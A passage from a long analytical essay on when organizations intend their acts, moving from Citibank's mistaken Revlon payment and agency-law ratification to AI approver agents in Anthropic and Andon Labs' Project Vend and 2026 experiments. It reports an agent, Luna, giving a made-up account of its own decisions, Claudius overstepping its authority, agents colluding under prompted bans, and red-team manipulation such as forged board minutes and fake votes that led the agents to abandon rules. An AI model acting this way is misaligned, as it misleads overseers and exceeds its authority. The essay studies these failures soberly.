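One could object that the approval was invalid, because the manager approved one payment and the software made another. If an approval applies to the approver's own description of the payment, then nobody approved the one that went out, but if it applies to the entry in the software, the approval was valid. Citibank seems to have treated approvals as applying to the entry, because the manager's email was enough for his colleague to release it as it stood. Bindschaedler and colleagues propose a design in which a program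 checks that the approved item is exactly the item that goes out. That wouldn't have helped here, because the manager had misunderstood the entry, and it didn't change after he approved it.

Adding approvers protects against such mistakes only if the approvers make different ones. Suppose each of three people overlooks a given error one time in ten. If their lapses are independent, all three will overlook it one time in a thousand. If the lapses come from the same wrong idea about the software, all three will still overlook it one time in ten. Three AI approvers built on the same model could easily share mistakes in this way.

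### When one act counts as another

The manager's email was only a message between colleagues, but the bank's rules made it an authorization. Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot gave an influential formal account of such effects in a 1996 paper on institutionalized power. They observed that organizations empower designated people, acting in particular roles, to create new states of affairs with normative significance, such as a marriage or a transfer of ownership. A central form of their analysis is:

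E<sub>x</sub>A ⇒<sub>s</sub> E<sub>y</sub>F

"E<sub>x</sub>A" means that x brings it about that A, and the arrow means "counts, in institution s, as". Here x is the manager, A is that the email is sent, s and y are both Citibank, and F is that the payment is authorized. So when the manager sends the email, this counts in Citibank as the bank authorizing the payment. The formula is Searle's "X counts as Y in context C", with added places for the person who acts and the party to whom the result is attributed.

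The arrow means "counts as", not "causes". *A dynamic logic of institutional actions*, by Herzig, Lorini and Troquard, treats these as two separate relations. A priest's gestures cause the air to move, but they count as marrying the couple only because of his role. A guest making the same gestures would move the air without marrying the couple.

Power also differs from permission, as *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language eFLINT* (2025) explains in describing a programming language for rules. If Citibank had told the manager to approve nothing on Fridays, approving a payment on a Friday would have broken that instruction but could still have committed the bank.

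Power is also different from the ability to make something happen. Marino, Sileno and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability*, model the difference with an owner who leaves goods with a broker to sell. In their simplified version, the broker loses the power to sell when it goes bankrupt but can still hand the goods in its shop to a buyer, which they call an illegitimate ability. Conversely, a broker that has sold the goods may still have a power to sell but nothing left to sell, which they call an ungrounded power. They propose that designers search for both mismatches before a system runs. A purchasing agent that can pay $800 without the approval its prompt requires has an illegitimate ability.

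That check would catch many badly built approval systems, but it wouldn't have caught the Citibank payment. Everybody who acted had both the power and the ability to do what they did, but they didn't know what they were doing, and Jones and Sergot's formula doesn't represent what agents know. The phrase "brings it about" covers accidents too. In *The logic of unwitting collective agency*, Sergot (2008) says that such expressions include unintentional consequences, and that the agents could be "simple computational devices". In *Formalising the institutional interpretation of actions in an extended BDI logic*, Adam, Demolombe and Louis (2008) likewise describe the existing logics of institutions as independent of mental attitudes, and set out to add beliefs and intentions. An approval can therefore be valid under Jones and Sergot's account without being informed.

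An institution could, however, include knowledge in the condition on the left of the arrow, for example with a rule that an email counts as authorization only if its sender knows where the principal is going. An uninformed approval would then be invalid, and the two kinds of approval would coincide in that institution. The formula would require knowledge but leave it undefined. The law of agency has a similar rule for approvals given after the event.

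### Ratification in the law of agency

In the law of agency, an "agent" is someone who acts on behalf of another, called the principal. In 2006 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors, published an influential summary of this law in the United States, the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*. Section 4.01 defines ratification as "the affirmance of a prior act done by another". Once ratified, the act has effect as if the agent had been authorized from the start.

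Suppose a purchasing clerk orders an $800 drive on Friday without the authority to do so. On Monday the company learns of the order and tells the seller it will honour the purchase. The company has ratified the clerk's act, and the seller can hold the company to the contract as if the clerk had had authority on Friday.

Section 4.04 requires capacity. DeMott, who oversaw the drafting of the *Restatement*, explains in *Ratification* that a principal in the United States must have existed when the agent acted, but needs legal capacity only when it ratifies. English law also requires capacity when the agent acts. In the example, the company must have the capacity. Whoever writes to the seller on Monday needs the power to act for the company, but doesn't have to be a principal. An AI approver that ratified purchases for a company would therefore not need a principal's capacity itself, though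 a court might still refuse to recognize it as the company's agent.

Under section 4.06, a ratification does not bind a principal who lacked knowledge of material facts without realizing it. DeMott illustrates how seriously courts take this with the Colorado case *Siener v. Zeff*. A man injured in a car accident hired a lawyer, who settled the claim for $25,000 without permission and disappeared with the money. The man then recovered $25,000 from a fund that compensates clients of dishonest lawyers. The other driver's insurer argued that by keeping this money he had ratified the settlement. The court held that this didn't clearly follow, since nothing he had signed indicated that taking money from the fund would approve what his lawyer had done.

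Courts differ on how much a principal must know to ratify an act. *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction from the federal Ninth Circuit, requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" made with complete knowledge of all relevant events. Under a North Carolina jury instruction published by the UNC School of Government, a principal has no duty to investigate, but a jury may treat him as knowing whatever a person of ordinary intelligence would have inferred. The Ninth Circuit went further in a case described by JD Supra. It held that a jury could find that a student loan company had ratified its debt collectors' unlawful calls by staying silent and taking the proceeds, even if it knew only enough to make a reasonable person investigate. The last two rules stop a principal from avoiding responsibility by choosing not to find out, so a court could hold a company to a ratification it made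 without full knowledge.

Unlike ratification, authority given in advance doesn't require anyone to know the facts of a particular transaction. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a principal creates this authority by indicating to the agent that the agent may act. DeMott points out that this consent can be very general and need not cover each deal separately. A company that tells its clerk to "keep us supplied with drives" has authorized purchases it will never hear about. Similarly, a payment formula approves whatever meets its conditions without anyone having to know the facts of a particular payment.

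French used "ratify" in another way. In his decision structures, people at one level decide something and a higher level ratifies it before the company acts. Nobody has exceeded their authority, so the higher level does not need to supply any that was missing, and French set no knowledge requirement. Ludwig (2017), in *Proxy Agency*, gives a similar example, in which the United States counts as having entered into a treaty when the Senate ratifies it. Citibank's manager ratified the payment in roughly French's sense but not in the sense of agency law, because the others had not exceeded their authority and he approved the payment before it went out.

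Citibank could have affirmed the payment afterwards. Suppose that on 12 August its directors had learned exactly what had happened and decided to let the lenders keep the money, hoping that Revlon would repay the bank. From then on it would have been fair to say that Citibank intended Revlon's lenders to have their principal back, but it would still have been false that Citibank intended this on 11 August. An intention settles what to do and guides later conduct, so Citibank couldn't have had it before the directors decided, even though the law can backdate the effects of their decision.

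How a rule binds an organization's members also affects whether the organization has anything to ratify. If the $500 limit in an AI purchasing team is only a sentence in a prompt, the purchasing agent can exceed it and the manager can later affirm the purchase, knowing the facts. A hard-coded gate that works prevents the unauthorized purchase, so every approval has to come before the purchase. The gate protects the company's money, but the approver has to decide without knowing how the purchase will turn out.

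### Whether the payment failed French's policy rule

French could reply that his theory already gives the right answer about Citibank. The payment passed the procedural recognition rule, since all the required people approved it, but it failed the policy rule. Giving away $886 million of the bank's own money to settle a customer's debt three years early did not fit any policy Citibank had. So, on his theory, Citibank did not make the payment intentionally.

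This is a good reply to the actual case, but it depends on how strange the mistake was. Suppose instead that the staff meant to pay interest to Revlon's lenders but typed the number of a different loan, whose borrower had already given Citibank the money for interest due that day. Three people approved the entry without noticing the wrong number. The payment went through the approval procedure and fits the bank's policy of passing on what borrowers owe. Yet Citibank did not intend to make that payment then, just as it did not intend to make the actual mistaken payment.

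French might answer that a corporate desire and a corporate belief have to *cause* the decision, and that the bank's belief was about Revlon. I think most readers would accept this, but it concedes that the bank needs a true belief about this particular payment, which has to come from what its members know or read in its records. French's account of reasons then needs the knowledge that he left out of his account of approval.

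Hard-coded rules would have the same gap. Citibank could have hard-coded a small part of its policy with software that blocked any payment of principal until the borrower's money arrived. This would have stopped the Revlon payment even though nobody understood the three fields, but it would have let the payment on the wrong loan through. A coded check can prevent the consequences of an uninformed approval, but it doesn't help the approvers understand what they are approving.

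### Four questions for an AI approver

These distinctions suggest four questions to ask about an AI agent that approves things for an organization:

1. Does the structure give it the power to approve?
2. Does it have the material facts?
3. Can it refuse for a reason drawn from the organization's policy?
4. Does its decision guide what the organization does next?

A job title such as "manager", which CrewAI gives to one of its agents, doesn't settle the first question. The structure has to ensure that both the agent's "yes" and its "no" take effect, so that the agent's power matches its ability, in Marino and colleagues' terms.

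The second question is hard because someone can have access to a fact without grasping it. Citibank's manual stated the rule about the three fields, and the fields were on the screen, but the manager still didn't know what the payment would do. A developer can likewise put a 200-page contract into an agent's prompt, and the agent may approve the purchase with no sign that page 140 affected its decision. As with the $800 drive, varying the request is a useful test. If the agent approves both a version in which the principal stays in the bank and one in which it leaves, it probably hasn't grasped where the principal goes, or doesn't see why that matters.

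For the third question, the agent must first be able not to approve. Marino and colleagues assume that an agent who can take a step need not take it, and think powers and duties are meaningful only on this assumption. A program that always returns "approved" therefore fails. An agent that refuses one request in ten at random can refuse, but it does no better than Gulf's coin-tossing executives. Its decisions should instead depend on the company's practices. If the photograph company stopped keeping backups, for example, its manager agent should become less willing to approve a backup drive.

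The last question is whether an approval or refusal guides what the company does afterward. Suppose the manager agent refuses a coffee machine on Friday, and on Monday a new run of the same agent, with no record of the refusal, approves the identical request. The refusal stopped one payment but didn't settle whether the company would buy the machine. An approval should also affect more than the payment. Once the company has approved a drive, its agents should stop looking for another and make time to install the one that is coming. Citibank's manager does well on this question, despite the mistaken payment, because the bank spent the following days trying to restore the arrangement he thought he had approved.

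List and Pettit's theory supports a functional view, on which an AI agent that meets all four conditions has done everything an approver needs to do, and its approval can express an intention of the organization. The agent's power and knowledge make the approval informed, and the approval's effect on later conduct makes it part of a plan. On this view, it doesn't matter whether the agent cares about its role.

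The opposing view is that a role-holder must also accept the role as binding. Hart's internal point of view and Ludwig's claim that people in organizations act intentionally in their roles both suggest such a condition. A trainee might believe that the purchase requests on his screen are an exercise. He might read them carefully and refuse the bad ones for good reasons, without knowing that the company acts on every answer. He would meet the four conditions, but he would be astonished to hear that he had spent $40,000, and we would naturally say that he never approved anything. An AI agent could be in a similar position if it treated real requests as a test, or if it merely continued a text in which a manager approves things.

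The law of agency gives some support to both views. According to the American Law Institute, an agency relationship, with its duty of loyalty, requires the agent's consent. But a person who lacks the capacity to take on such duties can ordinarily still have the power to change another's legal position. This rule is about persons, so it doesn't settle the matter for AI, but the same distinction fits the trainee fairly well. The company's spending followed its policy because of his judgments, which is a reason to count the purchases as the company's intentional acts. But he wasn't answerable for them as an approver, because he had never knowingly taken on that role.

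Defenders of the stronger view can argue that acceptance also affects conduct. An approver who regards the role as binding will keep refusing bad purchases when refusing becomes inconvenient, whereas one who only wants a bonus may stop once the bonus ends. Defenders of the functional view can account for this by asking the third question about a wider range of circumstances. The two views still differ about an agent that would refuse in all the same circumstances without regarding itself as bound by anything.

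## An AI chief executive that approves requests in Project Vend

In the second half of 2025, an AI agent called Seymour Cash approved and refused requests from another AI agent, Claudius, which ran a small shop in an office lunchroom. The customers were employees of Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, and they bought snacks with real money. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), published that December, describes this second phase of an experiment with Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents by letting them run businesses.

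### The shop and its rules

In the first phase Claudius worked alone and lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes far too cheaply. Its prompt included instructions to make a profit and not to order much more than the machine could hold, according to an extract that Willison reproduces.

For the second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs gave Claudius newer models, a web browser and an inventory system that always showed what it had paid for each item. They also gave it a colleague, Clothius, which designed T-shirts and other merchandise, and a boss, Seymour Cash. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson explains in *Reality*, a Latent Space podcast interview, that Claudius tended to say yes when people asked for free things. The team therefore prompted Seymour Cash to put profit first. The boss could set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius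 had to report back to it in a Slack channel.

In a message to Claudius, Seymour Cash listed "Key Rules" that required the chief executive's approval for all financial decisions and a margin of at least 50% on every price. These were prompted rules, since they reached Claudius as text and Anthropic describes no software that enforced them.

| Rule | What it consisted of | Who could depart from it |
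|---|---|---|
| The chief executive approves all financial decisions | A message from Seymour Cash | Claudius, by not asking |
| No price has a margin below 50% | The same message | Claudius, or Seymour Cash by making an exception |
| Claudius researches price and delivery time before it quotes them | An instruction to Claudius | Claudius, by quoting without research |
| A human makes every purchase | Claudius had no payment interface | Nobody in the shop, though the human could buy the wrong thing |

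Anthropic counts "forcing Claudius to follow procedures" among its most effective changes, but explains that it did this by prompting Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its research tools. Claudius could still have quoted a low price without checking, as it had in the first phase. Instead, it quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, and both were more realistic. Its tools had also improved, which explains some of the change, but a rule that Claudius could have ignored still seems to have changed its conduct a good deal.

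Anthropic hard-coded the purchasing rule simply by leaving out a tool, so that Claudius would always check with a human before buying anything. The human reviewer still had to use judgment. CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test* confirms that humans reviewed the purchase requests. In an earlier interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Autonomous Organizations*, Andon Labs' other founder, Axel Backlund, said that his team was lenient about big purchases but would refuse something like a $6,000 titanium cube.

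So the shop resembled the gated design from the photograph company, except that a human controlled the gate. Seymour Cash could approve a purchase, but its approval could not trigger the purchase.

### What changed under the chief executive

After Seymour Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. Seymour Cash refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but it granted about eight for each one it refused, which would make more than 800 approvals.

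A high approval rate does not by itself prove poor oversight, since a sensible clerk mostly brings her manager requests that deserve approval. If Claudius had learned which requests had no chance, it might have stopped making them. That could even explain how discounts fell so far under a chief executive that approved nearly every request.

The refunds are more informative. Seymour Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, and Anthropic points out that both gave up all the revenue, while a discount gives up only part of it. Some customers were presumably owed their money back. But if many of these refunds replaced discounts, as Anthropic suggests, Seymour Cash was applying a rule against discounts with little regard for the profit the rule was meant to protect.

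The shop as a whole did better, and weeks with a negative margin largely disappeared. Anthropic thinks this may have happened in spite of the chief executive. The chief executive's effect is hard to tell because the models, tools, prompts and locations kept changing during the same months, and employees grew tired of pressing for deals. There was also no second shop without a chief executive to compare with, and the figures come from the company that makes the model. The figures do show roughly how Seymour Cash behaved.

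Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the experiment, told CBS News that the two agents negotiated and eventually settled on a price. This is looser than the rule in Seymour Cash's message, under which Claudius asks and the chief executive decides.

### The onion contract

A product engineer asked Claudius whether it would agree in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions in January. Seymour Cash called the idea "brilliant" and drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. The engineer would buy the onions himself in January, and he and the shop would settle the difference between the market price and the agreed price. At a market price of $0.80, the shop would have owed him $60.

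Another employee then told the agents that the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 federal law, bans such contracts. Seymour Cash cancelled the plan and apologized for "the initial overreach".

Seymour Cash's approval was valid within the shop's structure, but it was not informed, because Seymour Cash had overlooked that the contract was illegal. The law is a well-known curiosity, and the model could probably have described it if asked. If so, Seymour Cash, like the Citibank manager, had the fact available and did not use it. Once somebody pointed it out, Seymour Cash changed the decision for the right reason.

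### The election

Claudius also had employees vote on a name for the new chief executive. An employee named Mihir proposed "Big Dawg", and a colleague claimed that their whole part of the organization had voted for it. Claudius believed this without evidence. Petersson recalls another participant claiming that Tim Cook, the head of Apple, had told him every Apple employee supported his suggestion, and Claudius added 164,000 votes.

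The colleague then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", and Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected the actual chief executive. Anthropic writes that the project's overseers had to take back control and give it to Seymour Cash. In Petersson's version, the human chief executive resigned the next day.

The DAO's program could not have made either mistake. It counted tokens, so nobody could add votes by claiming to have them, and a vote on one proposal could not be counted toward another. Claudius had to judge what counted as a vote and what the vote was about, and it got both wrong. The second mistake is more interesting here because Claudius confused the power to choose a name with the power to fill a position. Nobody had given the voters the power to fill it, so Mihir's election was invalid, but the overseers had to point this out.

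### The forged board papers

Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal reporters try the system for three weeks, starting in mid-November. *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025), by the Journal's Joanna Stern, describes what happened. The first version had no chief executive and used the older Sonnet 3.7 model. Reporters persuaded it to drop all prices to zero, and it bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, which it gave away. Stern had to approve each purchase in this version, so she presumably let the PlayStation through. Human approval protects the budget only if the approver wants to protect it, and Stern may have had less reason to because she was writing a story about the trial.

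The second version used Sonnet 4.5 and added Seymour Cash, an AI chief executive. Claudius could now place orders of up to $80 on its own. For a while the two agents refused price cuts and special requests, and Seymour Cash wrote that it had stopped the free promotion and would wait for sales.

Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, then posted a document purporting to show that the business was a public-benefit corporation whose mission included fun for the newspaper's staff. She added minutes of an invented board meeting at which the board suspended Seymour Cash's "approval authorities" and all for-profit vending.

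Neither agent believed this at first. Claudius told Seymour Cash that the minutes appeared fabricated and that somebody was trying to usurp its authority. Seymour Cash replied that Long must get one of four named people to confirm the meeting on the record, and that its authority stood "until proven otherwise". After the two agents talked it over, Seymour Cash accepted the board's decision, and everything in the machine was free again.

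Seymour Cash's check was weak even before it failed. The forged minutes named people in the Slack channel as members of an imaginary board, and the four witnesses may well have been among them. If so, Seymour Cash was asking the supposed board members themselves to confirm that the board had met.

Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius might have unraveled because its context window, the text a model can take into account at one time, had filled up, which makes it easier to lose track of goals. Graham added that the model had fewer safeguards than the one Anthropic offers to customers. Both points limit what the episode shows about AI approvers in general. But the design also has a problem that a better model would only reduce. Seymour Cash's authority and Long's minutes were both text that reached the agents through the same kind of channel. If Andon Labs had stored the chief executive's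 powers in a setting that only its staff could change, Long's minutes could not have affected those powers, though they could still have persuaded Seymour Cash to approve free snacks.

### Seymour Cash as an approver

The Citibank case suggested four criteria for assessing any AI approver: whether it has the power to approve, knows the material facts, can refuse on policy grounds, and guides what the organization does next. Seymour Cash does poorly on some and moderately well on others.

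The AI chief executive's power depended on Claudius's compliance. If Claudius had granted a discount after a refusal, nothing that Anthropic describes would have blocked it. Many human managers are in the same position, and their refusals still count because employees generally respect them. The drop in discounts suggests that Claudius generally respected refusals too, although Anthropic does not report how often it ignored them.

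Seymour Cash got most of its facts from Claudius, the agent that wanted its approval. Backlund recalls that Seymour Cash was strict about margins at first, but would agree to an exception when Claudius explained that a particular customer was in a difficult situation and should get a discount. Seymour Cash couldn't independently check the customer's story, which was often false because the office was full of people trying to trick the shop. It could also make simple factual errors of its own. In the message with the approval rule, it said the remaining gap to a $15,000 revenue target was $12,287.25, but by its own figures the gap was $12,350.80.

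Seymour Cash refused more than a hundred requests, so it did not simply approve everything. It is less clear whether it refused for the right reasons. An approver that cared about profit would have been at least as strict about refunds as about discounts. One could have tested this by giving Seymour Cash pairs of requests that cost the shop the same amount but were labeled differently.

The chief executive's decisions shaped what the shop did next, for a time. After it ended the free promotion at the newspaper, Claudius enforced the new prices, which is how an intention should work on Bratman's account. A forged document then ended the plan, but an intention can still be real when somebody abandons it for a bad reason. The shop's design also made it harder for decisions to last. Backlund explains that Claudius ran as several parallel branches, one for each conversation, which shared only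 some of their memory. A refusal in one conversation might not have reached the others.

On the functional view, some of Seymour Cash's approvals and refusals, such as the decision to start charging again, could express an intention of the shop. Agreeing to the onion contract and giving in to the invented board could not count as informed decisions, whatever effect they had in the shop.

### Applying a norm or playing a part

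On another occasion, an employee reported that people were taking items from the fridge without paying. Claudius asked this employee to become its security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. When a second employee pointed out that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone, it backed off and wrote, "This would need CEO approval anyway…"

This remark could come from an agent that knew a rule about authority, overstepped it, and returned to it when corrected. It could also be what an embarrassed employee in a story would say, produced by a model good at continuing stories. The difference matters to anyone who agrees with Hart that a role-holder must treat the rules of the role as a standard.

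The agents did more than repeat that the chief executive was in charge. Claudius questioned the board minutes before anyone suggested they were forged. Seymour Cash put the burden of proof on the person challenging its authority and specified what would count as proof. When it cancelled the onion contract, it described its earlier decision as an overreach rather than simply switching to a new one. Even the election can partly be understood as a misapplied rule, since Claudius seems to have understood that a vote can confer a position but missed that this vote couldn't.

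Other evidence favours the second reading. Seymour Cash told the manager of a small fridge to "build the empire", which sounds like a chief executive in a film. Backlund also noticed that attempts to trick Claudius usually failed when they took one or two messages, but always worked when somebody slowly built up a story over ten or more. If the agents were continuing a text, it makes sense that a long enough story about a coup would end with one, whereas the result should have depended on the evidence if they were judging who had authority.

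This pattern doesn't settle whether the agents have a concept of authority, because confidence tricksters use long stories on people for the same reason, and nobody concludes that their victims lack one. A longer story can also contain more apparent evidence. A more informative test would hold the length fixed and vary the quality of the evidence. Another would clear the agents' memory, show them that the minutes were forged, and see whether they treated the free snacks as a mistake to correct. Project Vend included neither test, and controlled tests of manager agents are a separate line of research.

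The agents' conduct fits fairly well with what Sellars calls pattern-governed behavior, which training produces and which need not involve any grasp of the pattern. They could apply the approval rule in a short exchange but stopped applying it in long ones, and they had nobody around them to uphold it. If one of Gulf's executives had been deceived by forged minutes, the lawyers or the company secretary would probably have objected. In the shop, Claudius and Seymour Cash had only each other, and when Claudius gave Mihir the chief executive's job, it was the human overseers who treated this as an error. The overseers filled the role of the officials in Hart's theory. To the extent that recognition rules were in force in this shop, as French's argument requires, this was largely due to humans rather than to its AI members.

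### An approver with its subordinate's blind spots

Anthropic observes that Seymour Cash shared many of Claudius's deficiencies, which it says makes sense because both ran on the same underlying model. The clearest example is the onion contract, where Seymour Cash looked at the proposal and missed the same problem Claudius had missed.

Citibank's three approvers also shared a mistake, but they had not persuaded each other of it. The shop's two agents often began with different views. Seymour Cash's prompt made it strict, Claudius argued on a customer's behalf, and according to Backlund they went back and forth until they agreed. An argument that convinces one copy of a model is likely to convince another, so Claudius may have been unusually able to persuade its boss.

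Petersson guesses that both agents were helpful assistants "deep down", whatever roles their prompts gave them, and that they drifted back to their trained behavior as hours of their own messages crowded out everything else. The founders sometimes woke up to find that the agents had been chatting all night. In one exchange, which had lasted nearly 13 hours by Seymour Cash's count, the two congratulated each other on "eternal transcendence". Anthropic eventually stopped this with more aggressive prompting.

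If the approver nearly always ends up agreeing with its subordinate, the approval step does little to make a decision the organization's own in French's sense. If the decisions would have been the same without Seymour Cash, it would be simpler to say that Claudius made them. The hundred or so refusals count against this, because in each the two agents did not end up agreeing to Claudius's request.

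List and Pettit's theory gives a slightly different result. Two copies of one model that talk until they agree will easily meet the theory's requirement for coherence, but they may not respond to the facts. For example, they can be consistent with each other while planning to trade illegal onion contracts.

An approver can still be useful when it runs on the same model as the agent making the request. People catch mistakes in their own letters when they reread them the next morning, and a second copy of a model could do the same if it saw the request without the first copy's arguments. Seymour Cash instead received Claudius's arguments at length. Andon Labs could have sent it a short form with the cost, the price and the reason for the request, and given Claudius no chance to argue. It could also have used another company's model as chief executive, although that might not help much if that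 model had also been trained to please. Anthropic reports no trial of either change, so it is unclear how much of the trouble came from the shared model and how much from the prompt or the agents' long conversations.

Clothius did better than the chief executive, so giving agents separate jobs apparently helped the shop more than putting one in charge of another. Clothius sold merchandise, often at a decent profit, and Anthropic credits this partly to a clear division of work that let Claudius concentrate on food and drinks.

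### Andon Labs' later shops

By spring 2026 Seymour Cash had a different job. Backlund told Latent Space that, with newer models, it looked after new projects, such as a mystery box, while Claudius handled daily requests. Claudius had become better at avoiding low prices and needed less supervision. The agents could also buy things on Amazon by operating the website themselves, which removed the old barrier to unsupervised purchases. Seymour Cash once told Claudius not to buy an item because it would do so itself. Claudius had already started the checkout, didn't read the message in time, and reported that it had placed the order. Seymour Cash replied that this was the third time Claudius had not followed its instructions and that they would have to talk about Claudius's job. Under the old barrier, Claudius could not have bought the item unsupervised, so Seymour Cash would have had no reason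 to give the instruction or the reprimand.

Andon Labs has since put AI agents in charge of larger businesses. In San Francisco, an agent called Luna runs a shop, Andon Market, with $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna hired two people. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, explains that their legal employer is Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay. So Luna hires on behalf of Andon Labs, and the company bears the resulting obligations.

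In *On Running a Real Business*, a blog post under its own name, Luna lists tinned seafood, greeting cards and staff schedules among the things it had approved without prior human approval. It turns to "the Board" when a tool breaks or it is unsure about strategy. This reverses the arrangement with Seymour Cash, because Luna doesn't need permission and decides for itself when a question is important enough to take to the Board.

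Luna's descriptions of its own decisions may be unreliable. The shop closed at weekends soon after it opened, and Luna said this gave the team a break and let it focus on operations. Backlund found that Luna had scheduled people to work those weekends. It had lost track of its scheduling tools, started keeping its own notes instead, and ended up with a mess. Luna seems to have come up with the explanation afterwards. It may still have intended to close, since it settled on closing and the shop stayed shut. But anyone who relied on the official statement would have got the organization's reason wrong, which is the problem Brown saw with inferring an institution's reasons from its procedure.

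An agent called Mona runs a café in Stockholm. It applied for the permits and interviewed the baristas by phone (Euronews, 2026), and it runs on Google's Gemini model, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026). Mona ordered 120 eggs, though the café had no stove. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account that the baristas put Mona's strangest purchases on a shelf labelled "Hall of Shame", where customers could see them. No rule had forbidden the eggs, and the order hadn't needed approval. The baristas still held Mona to a standard of sensible ordering, even though it had the authority to place orders.

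These shops provide limited evidence about AI approvers. Lichtenberg describes a lead agent that acts as chief executive over other agents for purchasing, customer messages and deliveries, but nobody has published figures on its approvals and refusals like those for Seymour Cash. The closest parallel to the forged board papers comes from a trial with about 25 journalists at Fortune magazine. One of them used Claude to write a letter on a hotel's letterhead, with the names of senior staff, telling an agent called Vendo to treat a request as officially approved. Vendo refused, which is a better result than the one at the Wall Street Journal. But people were also asking Vendo for firearms and marijuana at the time. If the letter was meant to authorize something of that kind, Vendo could have refused because of the goods, without deciding whether the letter was genuine.

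## Experiments that change how a rule binds the same AI agents

Too many things changed at once in Project Vend to show how Seymour Cash's approvals affected the shop. An experiment can run the same agents many times and change only the rule, or only the way it binds them. Several studies from 2026 come close to this. The researchers measured how closely AI agents keep to the structure around them, which the strengthening thesis depends on, though they weren't asking whether an organization can intend anything.

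### Fines in a market of two firms

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, gave each of two AI agents a firm to run. Each firm could make up to 100 units a round of two products, A and B. One firm could make A for $40 and B for $50, and the other had these costs reversed. Each product's price fell as the two firms' combined output of it rose. The agents could not send each other messages, but they saw up to 30 past rounds of quantities, prices and profits, and they kept notes for later rounds. Their prompts told them to maximize long-run profit.

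Economists call this a Cournot market. Two firms can collude in it without communicating if each leaves one product to the other. The experiment was meant to replicate an earlier study, and with that study's demand figures, if both firms compete as well as they can, each earns about $1,444 per round and the price is about $63. If each makes only the product that is cheaper for it to produce, in the most profitable quantity, each earns $1,800 and the price rises to $70.

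Some pairs of firms had no rule against collusion. Others had a prompted rule, a notice in every prompt that prohibited collusion, dividing the market and holding back output. The notice warned that the firms' decisions "may be monitored", but nothing happened to firms that ignored it.

The remaining pairs played under a published scheme of warnings and penalties, which the researchers call a governance graph. A program without a language model looked for signs of collusion in the market's results, such as one firm dominating a product. A firm under suspicion got a warning. If the signs persisted, it lost 35% of its profit for the round, then 75%, then all of it, and the program could eventually suspend it for several rounds. A firm could return to good standing by producing a more even mix of products. Before each round, each firm read a notice with its own status, the other firm's status,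 any penalties so far, and advice on how to recover.

The researchers ran each condition 90 times, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in six pairings. They graded collusion from tier 0 (none) to tier 4 (severe), based on how much more the firms specialized, and how much more one firm dominated each product, than under competition.

| | No rule | Prompted ban | Rules with sanctions |
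|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average tier, two GPT-5 Mini firms | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Average tier, two Grok-4 Fast firms | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| Average tier, two Gemini 2.5 Flash firms | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |

The ban alone made no reliable difference. It may have reduced collusion among the Grok-4 Fast firms, but the GPT-5 Mini firms colluded more with the ban than without it. Sanctions lowered the average tier in all six pairings.

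The program carried out the firms' choices even when they broke a rule. If an agent decided to make 90 units of A and none of B, its firm made them and paid any fine afterward. The experiment therefore tests rules enforced by penalties, not hard-coded ones. The firms broke the rules often. The program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, nearly five fines per run, and only 9 of the 90 runs had no warnings or penalties. The exception was suspension, during which code set a firm's output to zero, but the program suspended firms only 12 times.

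Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain why sanctions should deter collusion with an inequality:

pS ≥ Δπ

Here Δπ is the extra profit per round from colluding, p is the probability that the program detects the collusion and penalizes it, and S is the resulting loss. In the example above, Δπ is about $356. A 35% fine on a profit of $1,800 is $630, so it would deter a firm that had at least a 56% chance of paying it. The inequality doesn't depend on whether the firm accepts the rule, so it applies equally to a threat like the one Hart's gunman makes.

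It isn't clear, though, that the fines caused the difference. Firms under the ban had instructions not to divide the market but also to maximize their own profit. A firm that can make one product more cheaply will make more of it even when it competes, so an agent could easily have thought it was complying. In the other condition, firms received notices each round that corrected this misunderstanding and included an instruction to "diversify across commodities". Another group that received the notices without the fines would have shown whether the agents responded to the fines or to the advice.

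The advice also addressed exactly what the researchers measured, which did not include profit. In the earlier study, firms often settled near 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. That split would count as severe collusion by that measure, but under the same demand figures it earns each firm about $1,438 a round, slightly less than competing.

Whatever the explanation, the scheme of notices and penalties changed what the agents did, and a rule in their prompts mostly didn't. This is good evidence that a structure can guide AI agents more reliably than an instruction, but not that an organization intended anything, because the two firms didn't belong to one. The program that fined them was more like a competition authority than a company's board. If any group in this market resembled a single agent, it was a pair of firms that had divided the products between them as two branches of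 one monopolist would, and the sanctions tended to break up such pairs.

### A manager that can send work back

In a Leiden University study, *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026) had teams of five AI agents write business reports on gaming laptops from product specifications and customer reviews. In each team, a researcher collected the material, an analyst looked for patterns, a writer drafted the report and a critic checked it. The fifth agent was a manager.

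In half of the runs, the manager could only pass work forward and comment on it. In the other half, it could also return work up to twice per report, with instructions on what to fix, and its prompt gave it "absolute authority" to do so. Each kind of team wrote one report on each of 43 laptops, for a total of 86 runs. For each laptop, the same models filled the same roles in both teams.

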